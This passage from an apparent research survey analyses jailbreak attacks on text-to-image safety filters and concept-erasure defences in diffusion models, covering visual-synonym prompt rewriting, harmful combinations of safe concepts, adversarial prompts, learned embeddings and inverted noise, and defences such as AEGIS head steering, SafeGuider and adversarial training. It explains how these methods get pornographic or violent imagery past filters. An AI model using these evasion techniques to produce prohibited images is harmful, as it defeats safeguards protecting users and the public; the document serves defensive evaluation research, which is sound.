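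Rewriting a prompt takes about 5.5 seconds and needs no access to the image model, while MMA-Diffusion's search takes about 30 minutes. The rewritten prompts also read like ordinary language, so a filter that looks for garbled text is unlikely to stop them. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was about 185, compared with 6,500 for MMA-Diffusion and 34,000 for Ring-A-Bell.

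The researchers tested the attack on six image models, five of them commercial, with 1,000 prompts written by GPT-4. They measured the share of prompts that got past the safety checker, which they call the attack success rate. On DALL·E 3, this bypass rate was 78% for violence and 60.5% for pornography. On the open model SDXL, it was 100%, but four rival attacks also reached 100% there in a smaller comparison, which suggests that the set-up had no effective filter.

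Jin and colleagues tested this attack under the name PGJ. In their test, most of the prompts that got past the filters did not produce a harmful picture.

Rewriting can also leave traces of the original request. When Yihao Huang and colleagues checked the prompts for harmful content with GPT-4o, it flagged about 88% of the originals and 56% of the rewritten ones. A language model that processes the whole sentence can use the context around the replaced words.

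In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that even plain rewording, with no automated search, succeeded for 71.5% of prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The strongest optimised attack succeeded for 86.6%. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of four pictures evaded the safety checks and showed prohibited content.

### A definition based on the model

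In July 2026, Huang and colleagues extended the definition from single words to whole prompts and replaced human perception with the model's own embeddings and pictures. With the red paint prompt as the visual synonym (syn), the bloody crime as the explicit prompt (exp), the blue paint as the harmless control (ben) and E as the text encoder, their condition on the wording is:

cos(E(syn), E(ben)) − cos(E(syn), E(exp)) ≥ δ

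Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose the red paint prompt has a similarity of 0.9 to the blue paint prompt and 0.6 to the explicit one. The difference is 0.3, so the prompt passes this test for any margin δ up to 0.3. Its picture must also move away from the control's picture and towards the explicit prompt's picture.

The control makes the definition more precise than a comparison of "paint" with "blood" would be. Both paint prompts describe a spill, so the difference between their pictures should come mainly from the colour. But Huang and colleagues give no value for δ and no formula for measuring the change in the picture, so two teams could apply the definition differently.

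Their test prompts follow the definition only loosely. They produced the prompts with the 2024 rewriting method and do not report checking each one against the two conditions. One of their published violence prompts still mentions an injured person, so a filter could flag it by its wording alone.

Some of the pictures may not meet the definition either. The violence classifier did not flag about a third of the pictures generated from the violence synonyms with no defence in place. For the nudity synonyms, 136 of NudeNet's 252 detections were of male chests, bellies, feet and armpits.

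### Comparing the unfinished picture with an anchor

To follow how a prohibited picture emerges, Huang and colleagues compare each generation with one from a plainly worded prompt, which they call the anchor. The anchors are "A photo of a bloody violent scene" and "A photo of a nude person". They calculate the similarity for every layer l and denoising step t:

S(l, t) = cos(h(l, t, prompt), h(l, t, anchor))

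Here h stands for the layer's internal signals. The researchers calculated this for explicit prompts from I2P, for visual synonyms and for harmless prompts written by GPT-4o. They then rescaled the averages so harmless prompts were always at 0 and explicit prompts at 1.

At the start of generation, the visual synonyms were close to the harmless prompts. Partway through, they moved away from the harmless prompts and towards the explicit ones. Huang and colleagues call this delayed convergence.

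The rescaling makes the pattern easy to see but hides the size of the differences. If the harmless prompts had an average similarity of 0.60 to the anchor and the explicit prompts 0.62, a visual synonym at 0.61 would appear halfway between them.

The late shift may seem to conflict with other research on diffusion models. *Diffusion in Diffusion* (2023) introduced the text prompt at different points and found that the model responds to text mostly in the early steps and hardly at all once the main content is in place. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that each word's attention map, which shows the regions the word affects, takes on the shape of the final object early in the process.

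These findings are compatible if similarity to the anchor depends mainly on the text in early steps and on the picture in later ones. By definition, a visual synonym's text is unlike that of the explicit prompt, but its picture resembles the prohibited one. At first, every latent is mostly noise, so the differences between prompts come mainly from the text and similarity is low. In later steps, the latent contains a recognisable picture, so similarity is high. This rise is therefore expected from the definition alone. The experiment's main contribution is to show when it happens and to provide data for finding where.

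### Finding the layers and attention heads

Huang and colleagues next used a sparse regression to find the similarities that best separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones. Each prompt has one similarity score for every layer at every step. The regression gives each score a coefficient, η, and uses the weighted scores to predict whether the prompt is unsafe. Training minimises:

prediction error + λ · Σ |η(l, t)|

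The second term penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them towards zero and leaves mainly those that help the prediction. The researchers ran the regression twice, once with visual synonyms as the unsafe prompts and once with explicit prompts.

The important coefficients for explicit prompts were spread across many of the model's first layers, while those for visual synonyms were concentrated in deep cross-attention layers. An explicit prompt's wording is already close to the anchor's, so the similarity can show up almost immediately, whereas a visual synonym's similarity shows up only after the signals have passed through more of the model. Huang and colleagues conclude that harmless text probably turns into prohibited visual content in the deep layers.

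An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' contributions, so Huang and colleagues could repeat the analysis for individual heads. They kept the top 5% of layers and ran a second regression on the heads in the selected attention layers. About 10% of the heads, which they call semantic-injecting heads, accounted for nearly 70% of the total attribution (the combined size of the coefficients).

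These percentages are uncertain because the penalty tends to concentrate the result in a few heads, even when many contribute. The regression also had only 60 unsafe and 60 harmless prompts per concept but a very large number of similarity scores (just 50 layers over 50 steps would give 2,500). Neighbouring layers and steps often have similar scores, and a sparse regression may keep one and drop the others almost arbitrarily. A different sample of prompts could therefore select different heads.

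As a check, Huang and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked heads with five random ones. For each head, they kept the 20 generations with the highest peak similarity to the anchor, which gave 100 peak activations per group. The table shows how many came from unsafe generations.

| Concept | Unsafe prompts in the mix | Top five heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | Visual synonyms | 96 | 19 |
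| Nudity | Visual synonyms | 100 | 9 |
| Violence | Explicit | 100 | 56 |
| Nudity | Explicit | 100 | 63 |

The selected heads separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly. For visual synonyms, this is partly expected, because the regression selected heads that make this distinction. The results for explicit prompts are more informative, because those prompts were not used to select the heads.

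The mix of prompts may explain why the random heads seem to respond more to explicit prompts than to visual synonyms. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 I2P prompts per concept and had 200 harmless prompts. If they used all of these in the check, 60% of the prompts were explicit, and heads with no connection to the concept would have about 60 unsafe peaks out of 100. The random heads had 56 and 63. The 100 peaks are also not independent, because the same picture can be in the top 20 for several heads.

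The selected heads could be responding partly to other differences between the visual synonyms and the harmless prompts. The definition compares red paint with blue paint, but the harmless prompts in these experiments are a varied set of simple descriptions, not matched controls. The visual synonyms are rewritten requests for violence or nudity, so they probably describe more people and dark scenes. They may also contain more photographic terms, such as the camera settings in one of the published examples. Matched controls would rule out much of this alternative explanation.

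Attention maps provide some evidence that the heads respond to the prohibited content. In the published examples, the top heads focus on blood splatters or exposed skin, while randomly chosen heads focus on the background. But there are few examples, and the one for nudity uses an explicit prompt.

### Steering the selected heads

AEGIS head steering pushes the outputs of the selected heads away from the anchor at every denoising step. If v is a head's output and â is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the anchor's output for the same head, the rule is:

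v_new = v − α · ω · ‖v‖ · â

ω = min(1, max(0, cos(v, â) / β))

The size of the push grows with the strength α and the length of v. The gate ω determines how much of the push to apply. It is closed when the similarity to the anchor is zero or negative, opens gradually as the similarity rises, and is fully open once the similarity reaches the threshold β.

Suppose v has length 1 and a similarity of 0.2 to the anchor, and the strength is set to 1 and the threshold to 0.5. The gate is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the program subtracts 0.4 in the anchor's direction. This changes v's component in that direction from 0.2 to −0.2, whereas plain projection would change it to 0.

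The settings that Huang and colleagues use are much stronger. The table applies them to the same starting value of 0.2.

| Method | Strength α | Threshold β | Value after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | – | – | 0 |
| Worked example | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Setting for violence | 4.5 | 0.01 | −4.3 |
| Setting for nudity | 6.0 | 0.01 | −5.8 |

With the nudity setting, the new output is almost six times as long as the original and points almost directly away from the anchor. The rest of the head's contribution remains, but the part pointing away from the anchor is much larger.

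The gate is also almost an on/off switch, because a similarity of 0.01 opens it fully. Harmless pictures therefore avoid strong steering only if their similarity in the selected heads is close to zero or negative. Huang and colleagues found weak similarities for harmless prompts in the top-ranked heads and report that harmless look-alikes survive the steering, though they tested only five prompts per concept. They chose a low threshold because raising it towards 1 weakened the intervention and let some prohibited content through.

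Steering applies to about 9% of the heads for nudity and 11% for violence. It increases the time per picture from 3.11 to 3.99 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A provider has to repeat the search for heads on each new backbone.

### Do these heads cause the prohibited picture?

A high similarity to the anchor shows that a head's output changes along with the prohibited content, but not that the head produces that content. In cross-attention, the queries come from the unfinished picture, so the same correlation would appear whether a head adds blood to the picture or responds to blood that other parts of the model have already started to draw.

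Steering provides stronger evidence because it shows what happens when the heads are changed. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it lowered the share of flagged visual synonym pictures from 98% to 3% for nudity and from 65% to 0% for violence. These heads can clearly affect whether the content appears. But steering this strong might remove the content even if the heads normally play only a small part in drawing it. Adding visual synonyms to ESD's tuning data worked at least as well without selecting any heads. Blocking the pictures therefore does not confirm this explanation of how they arise.

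Huang and colleagues also steered randomly chosen heads. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which rises as generated pictures become less like real ones. The unmodified model scored 68.6.

| Concept | Heads steered | Visual synonym pictures flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Selected | 3% | 69.0 |
| Nudity | Random | 0% | 260.1 |
| Violence | Selected | 0% | 66.7 |
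| Violence | Random | 0% | 548.7 |

Steering random heads also removed the prohibited content, but it ruined the pictures. The comparison shows that selecting the right heads preserves quality, but not that the prohibited content depends on those heads, because a ruined picture contains no recognisable nudity or gore regardless of which heads normally produce them. The random heads may carry more general information, such as the layout of the scene, which would explain the damage.

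A more gradual intervention could provide better evidence. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, score each cross-attention head for its relevance to a visual concept, then weaken the heads to test whether the scores are meaningful. A similar test of AEGIS head steering would show whether the prohibited content fades before the rest of the picture deteriorates. Researchers could also swap the selected heads' outputs between the red paint and blue paint prompts. If those heads cause the resemblance to blood, the resemblance should move to the other picture.

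The method also leaves more violations on a newer backbone, FLUX.1. Huang and colleagues repeated the search for heads on this model, but steering still left 40% of the nudity synonym pictures flagged, down from 85%, and 26% of the violence synonym pictures, down from 58%. The model may have other ways to produce the content, or it may need different settings.

### When each part is safe

A visual synonym prompt produces a picture that looks prohibited in itself. Other prompts produce pictures in which every object is recognisable and harmless, but viewers infer something harmful from the combination.

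In an early example, *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Tong Liu, Zhixin Lai and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with 1,400 prompts that ask for a scene containing a sign. The scene and the words on the sign are each meant to be safe, but together they convey hate, physical harm, fraud or pornography. GPT-4o classified between 7% and 69% of the pictures as unsafe, depending on which model made them.

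DALL·E 3's rate of 68% covers only the pictures it returned. It blocked about 23% of requests, so about 52% of all requests produced unsafe pictures. The judge was also unreliable, agreeing with human labels on only 74% of a sample of 482 pictures. Models better at drawing legible text generally had higher rates, because the combination works only if viewers can read the sign.

*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies combinations of objects, people and places without written text. Its benchmark, TwoHamsters, first appeared in April 2026 and contains about 20,000 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts. A syringe and white powder, for example, can each appear in a harmless picture, but together they suggest drug use. Experts selected the pairs from candidates generated by a language model. A picture counts as a violation only if it contains both concepts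 and conveys the harmful meaning.

FLUX.1 drew both concepts in 99.35% of its pictures from the unsafe combinations, and only 0.93% of those pictures were safe. On the ten pairs with the most prompts, SDXL avoided a violation 22.75% of the time, mostly because it failed to draw both concepts as the prompt asked. When it did draw both, only 6.22% of the pictures were safe. Models may therefore produce more of these violations as they get better at following prompts.

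How serious these failures are depends on the pair. The 51 pairs include a city with a sandstorm and the Earth with a meteor, ordinary subjects for an illustration that a provider may have good reason not to block. The automatic judge is also much less reliable on new combinations. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83 on TwoHamsters, but at 0.49 on another dataset whose combinations were absent from its training data.

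Zhang and colleagues tested existing filters on either the prompts or the pictures. Only about 8% of the test samples were harmless, so a filter could have high precision even if it wrongly flagged many of them. The last column therefore gives the false-positive rate, calculated from the published recall, precision and accuracy.

| Filter | What it checks | Unsafe combinations caught | Harmless samples flagged |
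|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 83.1% | about 35% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.9% | about 1% |
| Multi-Headed Safety Classifier | Picture | 21.5% | under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker | Picture | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks, misses more than half of the unsafe combinations. The April version of the paper gave its recall as 41%. The text classifier catches the most, but it also flags about a third of the harmless samples, much as it did with ordinary captions in Wang and colleagues' test. The prompts' wording may also help the classifier, because the language model that wrote them was told to express the risk through the interaction between the two concepts.

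Training a filter on these combinations helps mainly with the pairs it has seen. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier on half of the samples, its recall rose from 21% to 91%, but the test samples could contain the same pairs as the training data. When the researchers kept the test pairs out of the training data, recall was 68%. New combinations can also become offensive as social associations change, so no fixed list of pairs can cover them all.

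Concept removal suits this problem poorly because each concept has many legitimate uses. Zhang and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on SDXL with the ten most common pairs. KSCU, the method with the highest overall score, increased the share of prompts that avoided a violation from 22.75% to 44.62%. Much of this improvement came from the model leaving out one or both concepts. Among pictures that contained both, the safe share rose only from 6.22% to 13.13%.

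The researchers also found that CLIP embeds pictures of unsafe combinations close to pictures of the safe concepts they contain, rather than in a separate cluster. This may be why the filters based on CLIP miss so many of these pictures. It could also be a problem for AEGIS head steering, which needs an anchor that prohibited pictures come to resemble. A bloody scene can serve as an anchor for many visual synonyms, but no single picture represents all the harmful meanings that safe concepts can convey together.

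## Adversarially optimised inputs as a stress test

Researchers stress-test safety measures with automated searches for adversarially optimised prompts. A successful search proves that the model can still produce the prohibited content, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the model may no longer be able to produce it or the search may have been too weak.

For concept removal, the tests usually compare the edited model with the original. Fengpeng Li and colleagues write the attacker's goal as finding the input c* that minimises:

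‖ε_new(z, c*) − ε_old(z, c)‖²

Here c is the name of the removed concept, ε_old is the original model's noise prediction and ε_new is the edited model's. In the earlier ESD example, the original model predicted 0.24 for the concept's name, and training moved that prediction to 0.16. The search looks for another input, c*, that brings the edited model's prediction back towards 0.24, and the words in c* need not resemble the name.

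### What the attacker has and what the search changes

Some searches change an embedding directly instead of the prompt, which gives them more freedom because an embedding can take values that no typed word produces. Textual inversion, which people normally use to personalise a model, learns an embedding from example pictures of a person or object. Concept Inversion, which researchers at NYU Tandon presented in 2024, uses learned embeddings to bring back removed concepts.

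An attack can also change the starting noise. Latent inversion runs denoising backwards from an existing picture to find noise that leads to it. The edited model then starts from this noise instead of random values.

| Test | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt | Text encoder |
| MMA-Diffusion | Prompt | Text encoder |
| P4D | Prompt | Edited model and original model |
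| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompt | Edited model |
| Concept Inversion | Learned embedding | Edited model and example pictures |
| Latent inversion | Starting noise | An example picture, and the edited model or its original |

An attacker who can only type prompts into a service's text box can still use a public text encoder to search for an adversarial prompt, which may work if the service uses a similar encoder. Attackers normally need control over the model to manipulate embeddings or starting noise. However, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *M-ErasureBench* that personalisation and image-editing tools already rely on these inputs, so a service with such features may also be exposed.

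### The attacks of 2023 and 2024

The four prompt attacks in the table appeared within about a year. *Prompting4Debugging* (2023) introduced P4D, which uses an unrestricted diffusion model to guide its search for prompts. The paper reports that, of the I2P prompts existing safety mechanisms had handled, P4D could turn about half into problematic ones. A month later, *To Generate or Not?* (2023) introduced UnlearnDiffAtk and proposed it as a benchmark for models with a concept, style or object removed. MMA-Diffusion followed in 2024.

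*Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023) also shows how much an attack's success rate can depend on the settings of the search, as well as on the defence. Doubling the length of the optimised text raised the success rate from 15% to 36% against ESD and from 21% to 42% against the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, but only from 87% to 94% on the unprotected model.

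Some later studies reuse a fixed set of attack prompts, which takes little compute and lets them compare many defences on the same inputs. Others repeat the search for prompts against each defended model, which is usually a harder test. The earlier rise from 20% to 76% for ESD came from such a search. The undefended Stable Diffusion 2.1 may show the same difference, since it resisted most of the fixed MMA-Diffusion prompts but almost none of those from a new UnlearnDiffAtk search.

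### Prompts, learned embeddings and starting noise compared

Weng and colleagues tested all three kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after using ESD, UCE and Receler to remove ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, dogs and trucks. They generated 150 pictures of each concept with plain prompts and used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the share of pictures that still contained the removed concept. The original model's rate was 96.1%.

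| Input | Model used to find it | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Original | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding | Edited | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted noise, empty prompt | Original | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted noise, empty prompt | Edited | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

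Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts, was the only method that Ring-A-Bell did not weaken. It also protected against embeddings learned on the original model, but only partly against embeddings learned on the edited model and hardly at all against inverted noise.

The rates differ widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. With plain prompts, ESD's rate was 10% for birds and 59% for automobiles. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are harder to remove because they vary so much in appearance. If so, broad concepts such as violence may be harder still, but the benchmark does not include them.

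Adding slight random noise to the example pictures made embeddings learned on the original model more effective. ESD's rate rose from 41% to 74% and UCE's from 36% to 54%, while Receler's barely changed. An attacker may therefore be able to do considerable damage without access to the edited model's weights.

Inverted noise worked best with an empty prompt, probably because these removal methods mainly change the model's response to text. UCE edits only the layers where text enters, so with an empty prompt the edited model may behave almost like the original. This would explain why UCE's reproduction rate was 95% with noise from either model. When the prompt named the removed object, reproduction fell but stayed above 50% for every method when the noise came from the edited model.

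The high percentages for inverted noise are weaker evidence of what the model has retained than they appear. The noise is made from a picture that already contains the object, so it preserves much of that picture. A model may be able to reconstruct an airplane from such noise without having learned to draw airplanes. A useful control would be to invert pictures of something the original model never learned and measure how often they are also reconstructed.

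Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE. At one step in denoising, it uses cross-attention to find the regions linked to the removed concept and replaces them with fresh noise. In tests with inverted noise and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced reproduction of the concept from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE and from 94% to 42% for Receler.

### Destroyed, or only hard to reach

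A removed concept can return because the model still contains it or because the attack supplies it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways removal could work. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from the concept when the prompt names it, but the model can still draw it. Destruction-based removal makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input.

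They tested seven removal methods on ten objects and three art styles. Besides optimised inputs, they used two tests that gave the edited model part of a picture. In one, the edited model filled in a masked area. In the other, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. Another test added extra noise at every step so that generation could move further from its usual path. They ran this test several times and kept the picture that best matched the removed concept.

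For five of the methods, the table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. RECE repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and removes them through direct calculation. STEREO is a form of adversarial training, and gradient ascent trains the model to be less likely to generate pictures of the concept.

| Test | UCE | ESD-u | RECE | STEREO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
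| Prompt that names the concept | 4.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 26.8% | 16.6% | 7.2% | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Learned embedding | 71.2% | 31.8% | 58.2% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| Picture started by the original model (10 steps) | 62.1% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Extra noise | 21.9% | 27.7% | 13.0% | 1.1% | 2.7% |

Relying on one test can be misleading. Under UnlearnDiffAtk alone, RECE looks almost as robust as gradient ascent, but learned embeddings brought the concept back in 58% of pictures. STEREO resisted both kinds of optimised input, but when it finished pictures that the original model had started, the concept appeared in about a fifth of them. The masked-picture test did little to distinguish the methods. The classifier detected the concept in 62% to 69% of pictures for every method, but its input was the whole picture, including the parts that the researchers had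 left visible.

Lu and colleagues class gradient ascent as destruction, and UCE and both versions of ESD as avoidance. Several methods, including STEREO, fall between the two groups. The pictures generated in place of the removed concept also fit this distinction. As removal became stronger, gradient ascent tended to keep producing the same neighbouring concept, while ESD produced varied pictures, much like those generated without a prompt.

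Some of gradient ascent's resistance may come from general damage to the model rather than from removal of the target concept, since such damage would also make a removed object harder to recover. The model trained with gradient ascent drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE.

A year and a half later, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested removal by changing the model's internal signals instead of its input:

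1. They run the original and edited models on pairs of prompts that describe the same scene and differ only in the concept, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other.
2. A sparse autoencoder, trained on the original model, breaks the internal signals down into features.
3. The program selects 30 features that respond to the concept in the original model but respond less after removal.
4. During generation, it adds the original model's typical response for those features to the edited model's signals. The prompt and weights stay the same.

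On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers could test five methods of removing nudity, using only prompts for which removal had worked. When they added the selected features, nudity was detected again in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with at most 6% for random features. Of 67 combinations of concept and removal method, 40 met the researchers' criterion for recovery. These were 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for art styles and copyrighted material.

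These figures are probably too high, because Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the test, reported the stronger result for each combination, and based some decisions on test scenes they had already seen. They then fixed the method in advance and generated new pictures for the cat removed with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with 76% in the main results and none with random features. In a small test on FLUX.1-schnell, a dog breed reappeared in 11 of 48 pictures, but also in 8 of 48 with random features.

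Detectors also counted some partial recoveries, such as cat fur without a cat. Human ratings are better evidence that full recovery is possible. In a separate sample of cat pictures, raters judged that 10 of 20 showed a cat in the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

The added signals come from the original model, and they can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore do not establish how much of the concept the edited model itself retains, but their results show that it can still turn the right internal signals into a picture of the concept. This is unsurprising for methods such as UCE, which edit only cross-attention.

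Recovering an erased concept more strongly suggests that the model kept it when the test supplies less information about the concept. A short optimised prompt can carry little visual detail, so the 27% that UnlearnDiffAtk achieved against UCE is good evidence of retained knowledge. Recovery with learned embeddings is weaker evidence because the embeddings are learned from pictures of the concept, and recovery with inverted noise is weaker still because the noise can carry most of a finished picture.

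### When the difference matters

The distinction matters most when a developer publishes the edited weights. Every user then has the access to the edited model that Weng and colleagues call rarely realistic, and can learn embeddings, choose the starting noise and change internal signals without anyone monitoring them. Weng and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought back removed concepts. A concept that is only hard to reach will probably come back once one person shares a working embedding.

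The NYU Tandon announcement applies this argument to publicly released models. NYU Tandon researchers tested Concept Inversion against seven removal methods and recovered hate symbols, trademarked objects and celebrity likenesses. Chinmay Hegde, who led the work, concludes that developers need to change the training instead of fixing the model afterwards. Experiments by Friedrich and colleagues suggest this would help but not solve the problem, since their models still made unsafe pictures after training on filtered data.

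A concept that remains hidden in a model is less dangerous when people use the model through a service, because they can normally provide only text, and the provider can add filters and block accounts. The main risk is that users can find or copy a prompt that still produces the content. An edit that leaves the concept in the model may be good enough if ordinary prompts, visual synonyms and transferred optimised prompts all fail to produce it. If the service accepts pictures for editing or personalisation, the provider should also test those inputs.

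P4D, Shi and colleagues' feature test and the transferred attacks in M-ErasureBench all require access to the original, unrestricted model, a requirement that deserves more attention than it usually gets. An attacker with that access can use the original to make the prohibited picture, so these tests are most useful for diagnosing what removal has changed. They represent a realistic threat mainly when the edited model can do something the original cannot, such as produce higher-quality images. Attacks that don't need the original are more relevant to a developer who releases only the edited model.

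### Training against the attack

Adversarial training includes the attacker's search in the removal process. It has two levels:

- Inner search: find an input c* that minimises ‖ε_new(z, c*) − ε_old(z, c)‖².
- Outer training: change the weights to minimise ‖ε_new(z, c*) − target‖² + λ · (damage to other concepts).

The inner search finds an input that still makes the model generate the erased concept, and the outer training makes that input harmless. This changes the model, so the program has to search again. Repeating a full search would be slow, so AEGIS adversarial erasure takes only one search step in each of its 1,000 training rounds. The weight λ determines how strongly training protects other concepts.

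AdvUnlearn adds adversarial training to ESD's objective by replacing the concept's name with an adversarial prompt. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts, then uses them to fine-tune the model. Receler and the erasure method AEGIS also train against such prompts.

Fengpeng Li and colleagues tested these methods on nudity. The table shows the share of prompts for which each attack succeeded.

| Model | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell |
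|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unmodified | 100% | 100% | 83.1% |
| With ESD | 87.9% | 73.2% | 69.7% |
| With AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% |
| With Receler | 65.5% | 64.8% | 20.4% |
| With STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% |
| With AEGIS adversarial erasure | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% |

All four adversarially trained methods did better than ESD, but the gains varied greatly. The percentages for UnlearnDiffAtk imply a test set of 142 prompts, so STEREO and AEGIS adversarial erasure differ by only eight prompts on that attack.

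A separate comparison suggests that the improvement came more from the learned target in AEGIS adversarial erasure, which defines the concept more broadly, than from the adversarial prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded for 65% of prompts against AdvUnlearn, which trains against attacks, compared with the 26% reported earlier for ESD with the learned target and no adversarial prompts. Combining the two approaches by giving AdvUnlearn the same target worked best, reducing the rate to 6%.

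AdvUnlearn also looks much stronger in other research. Huang and colleagues detected nudity in only 1% of pictures from Ring-A-Bell prompts, compared with the 60% success rate in the table. The version they used retrains the text encoder, whereas Fengpeng Li and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the denoiser so that all the methods would change the same part of the model. The two teams may also have used different prompts, but the choice of component probably matters a great deal, because an encoder that no longer passes on the concept can block many prompts at once. However, users of an open model could restore the original encoder.

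Adversarial training protects best against inputs like those its own search produces. AEGIS adversarial erasure searches by minimising the same kind of distance as the attacks in its evaluation, so the attack prompts are close to in-domain for it. Other inputs can still get through. In M-ErasureBench, Receler stopped Ring-A-Bell prompts but not inverted noise, and STEREO was much weaker against P4D than against UnlearnDiffAtk. Huang and colleagues' version of AdvUnlearn let through 1% on Ring-A-Bell but 17% on visual synonyms.

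### What a fair adaptive attack requires

Most of these tests use attacks that existed before the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is designed to defeat that specific defence. An adaptive attack is informative only if it searches for prompts against the complete defended system. The search must also reward both getting past the defence and producing the prohibited picture, because a search that rewards only evasion can end with a harmless prompt.

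The search also needs enough time, as the longer attack on GuardT2I showed. An attacker who knows the defence should succeed at least as often as one who does not, since the informed attacker can still use the older attack. A lower success rate for the informed attacker suggests that the adaptive search is weak.

The test of AEGIS head steering does not fully meet these conditions. Huang and colleagues give the attacker full knowledge of the selected heads and let the search adjust part of the prompt's embedding. It minimises:

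δ · (activation in the guarded directions) + (1 − δ) · (distance from the original prompt)

The setting δ determines how much the search favours evasion. As Huang and colleagues increased δ, activation in the guarded directions fell and the input moved far from the original prompt, but the share of unsafe pictures stayed near zero. They conclude that the defence targets components the model needs to generate unsafe content.

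However, neither part of the objective rewards an unsafe picture. The second part keeps the input close to a prompt that produced an unsafe picture without the defence, but that prompt may not produce one when steering is active. A search that rewarded unsafe pictures directly could look for inputs that act through the roughly 90% of heads the method does not steer.

Steering can also continue when activation falls. The gate is fully open once similarity reaches 0.01, so if an attacker reduces a head's similarity to the anchor from 0.20 to 0.02, the program still steers that head at full strength. The search may therefore have made steady progress on its objective without weakening the defence.

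The results of ordinary attacks also suggest that the adaptive attack's search was weak. Ring-A-Bell prompts, which were not designed for this defence, still produced detected nudity in 9% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 48% on FLUX.1. The adaptive attack's near-zero success rate is therefore poor evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

SafeGuider's test comes closer to the requirements. Qi and colleagues start from P4D prompts and optimise them using the MMA-Diffusion objective, which favours prohibited content, plus a term for getting past SafeGuider's recogniser. They calculate the success rate by multiplying the share of prompts that pass the recogniser by the share of those that produce detected nudity. The rate was 87.22% for the original prompts without SafeGuider and 0.46% with it.

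When the search considered only evasion, 7.34% of prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those still produced nudity, for a combined rate of 0.98%. Giving evasion and nudity equal weight produced the best combined rate, 1.84%. Qi and colleagues attribute the low rate to the conflict between these two aims. The percentages imply a set of 218 prompts, so the best attack succeeded for about four, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 1% to 5%.

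Qi and colleagues also tried two simpler attacks. Adding extra end-of-sequence tokens to the prompts made no difference. Replacing the end-of-sequence embedding with one from a harmless prompt got past the recogniser, but they dismiss this attack because nobody can turn the altered embeddings back into a prompt. That is a good reason when a service accepts only text, but not when an attacker runs the model and can supply embeddings directly. Such an attacker, however, could also leave SafeGuider out.

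The main limitation of the 1.84% success rate is that it covers only prompts that pass the recogniser. SafeGuider still makes pictures from edited versions of the prompts it flags, and some of these pictures contain nudity. The rate therefore doesn't measure the risk that an adaptive attacker could search for prompts that remain harmful after editing.

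## The same defences tested on all three kinds of prompt

Huang and colleagues tested AEGIS head steering alongside 16 existing defences. They used the same kinds of prompt and the same judges throughout, and ran each existing defence with its official code and default settings. They report results for 15 of the 16, leaving out SalUn, a concept-removal method, because it badly damaged ordinary pictures.

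### Nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The table shows the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged, counting all nine of the labels that Huang and colleagues use.

| Defence | I2P | MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell | Visual synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 73% | 94% | 98% |
| ESD | 39% | 58% | 96% | 80% |
| SAFREE | 13% | 38% | 77% | 44% |
| SAeUron | 11% | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| SafeGuider | 7% | 9% | 22% | 37% |
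| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 8% | 1% | 17% |
| CAD | 4% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| ConceptPrune | 3% | 5% | 19% | 11% |
| AEGIS head steering | 2% | 1% | 9% | 3% |

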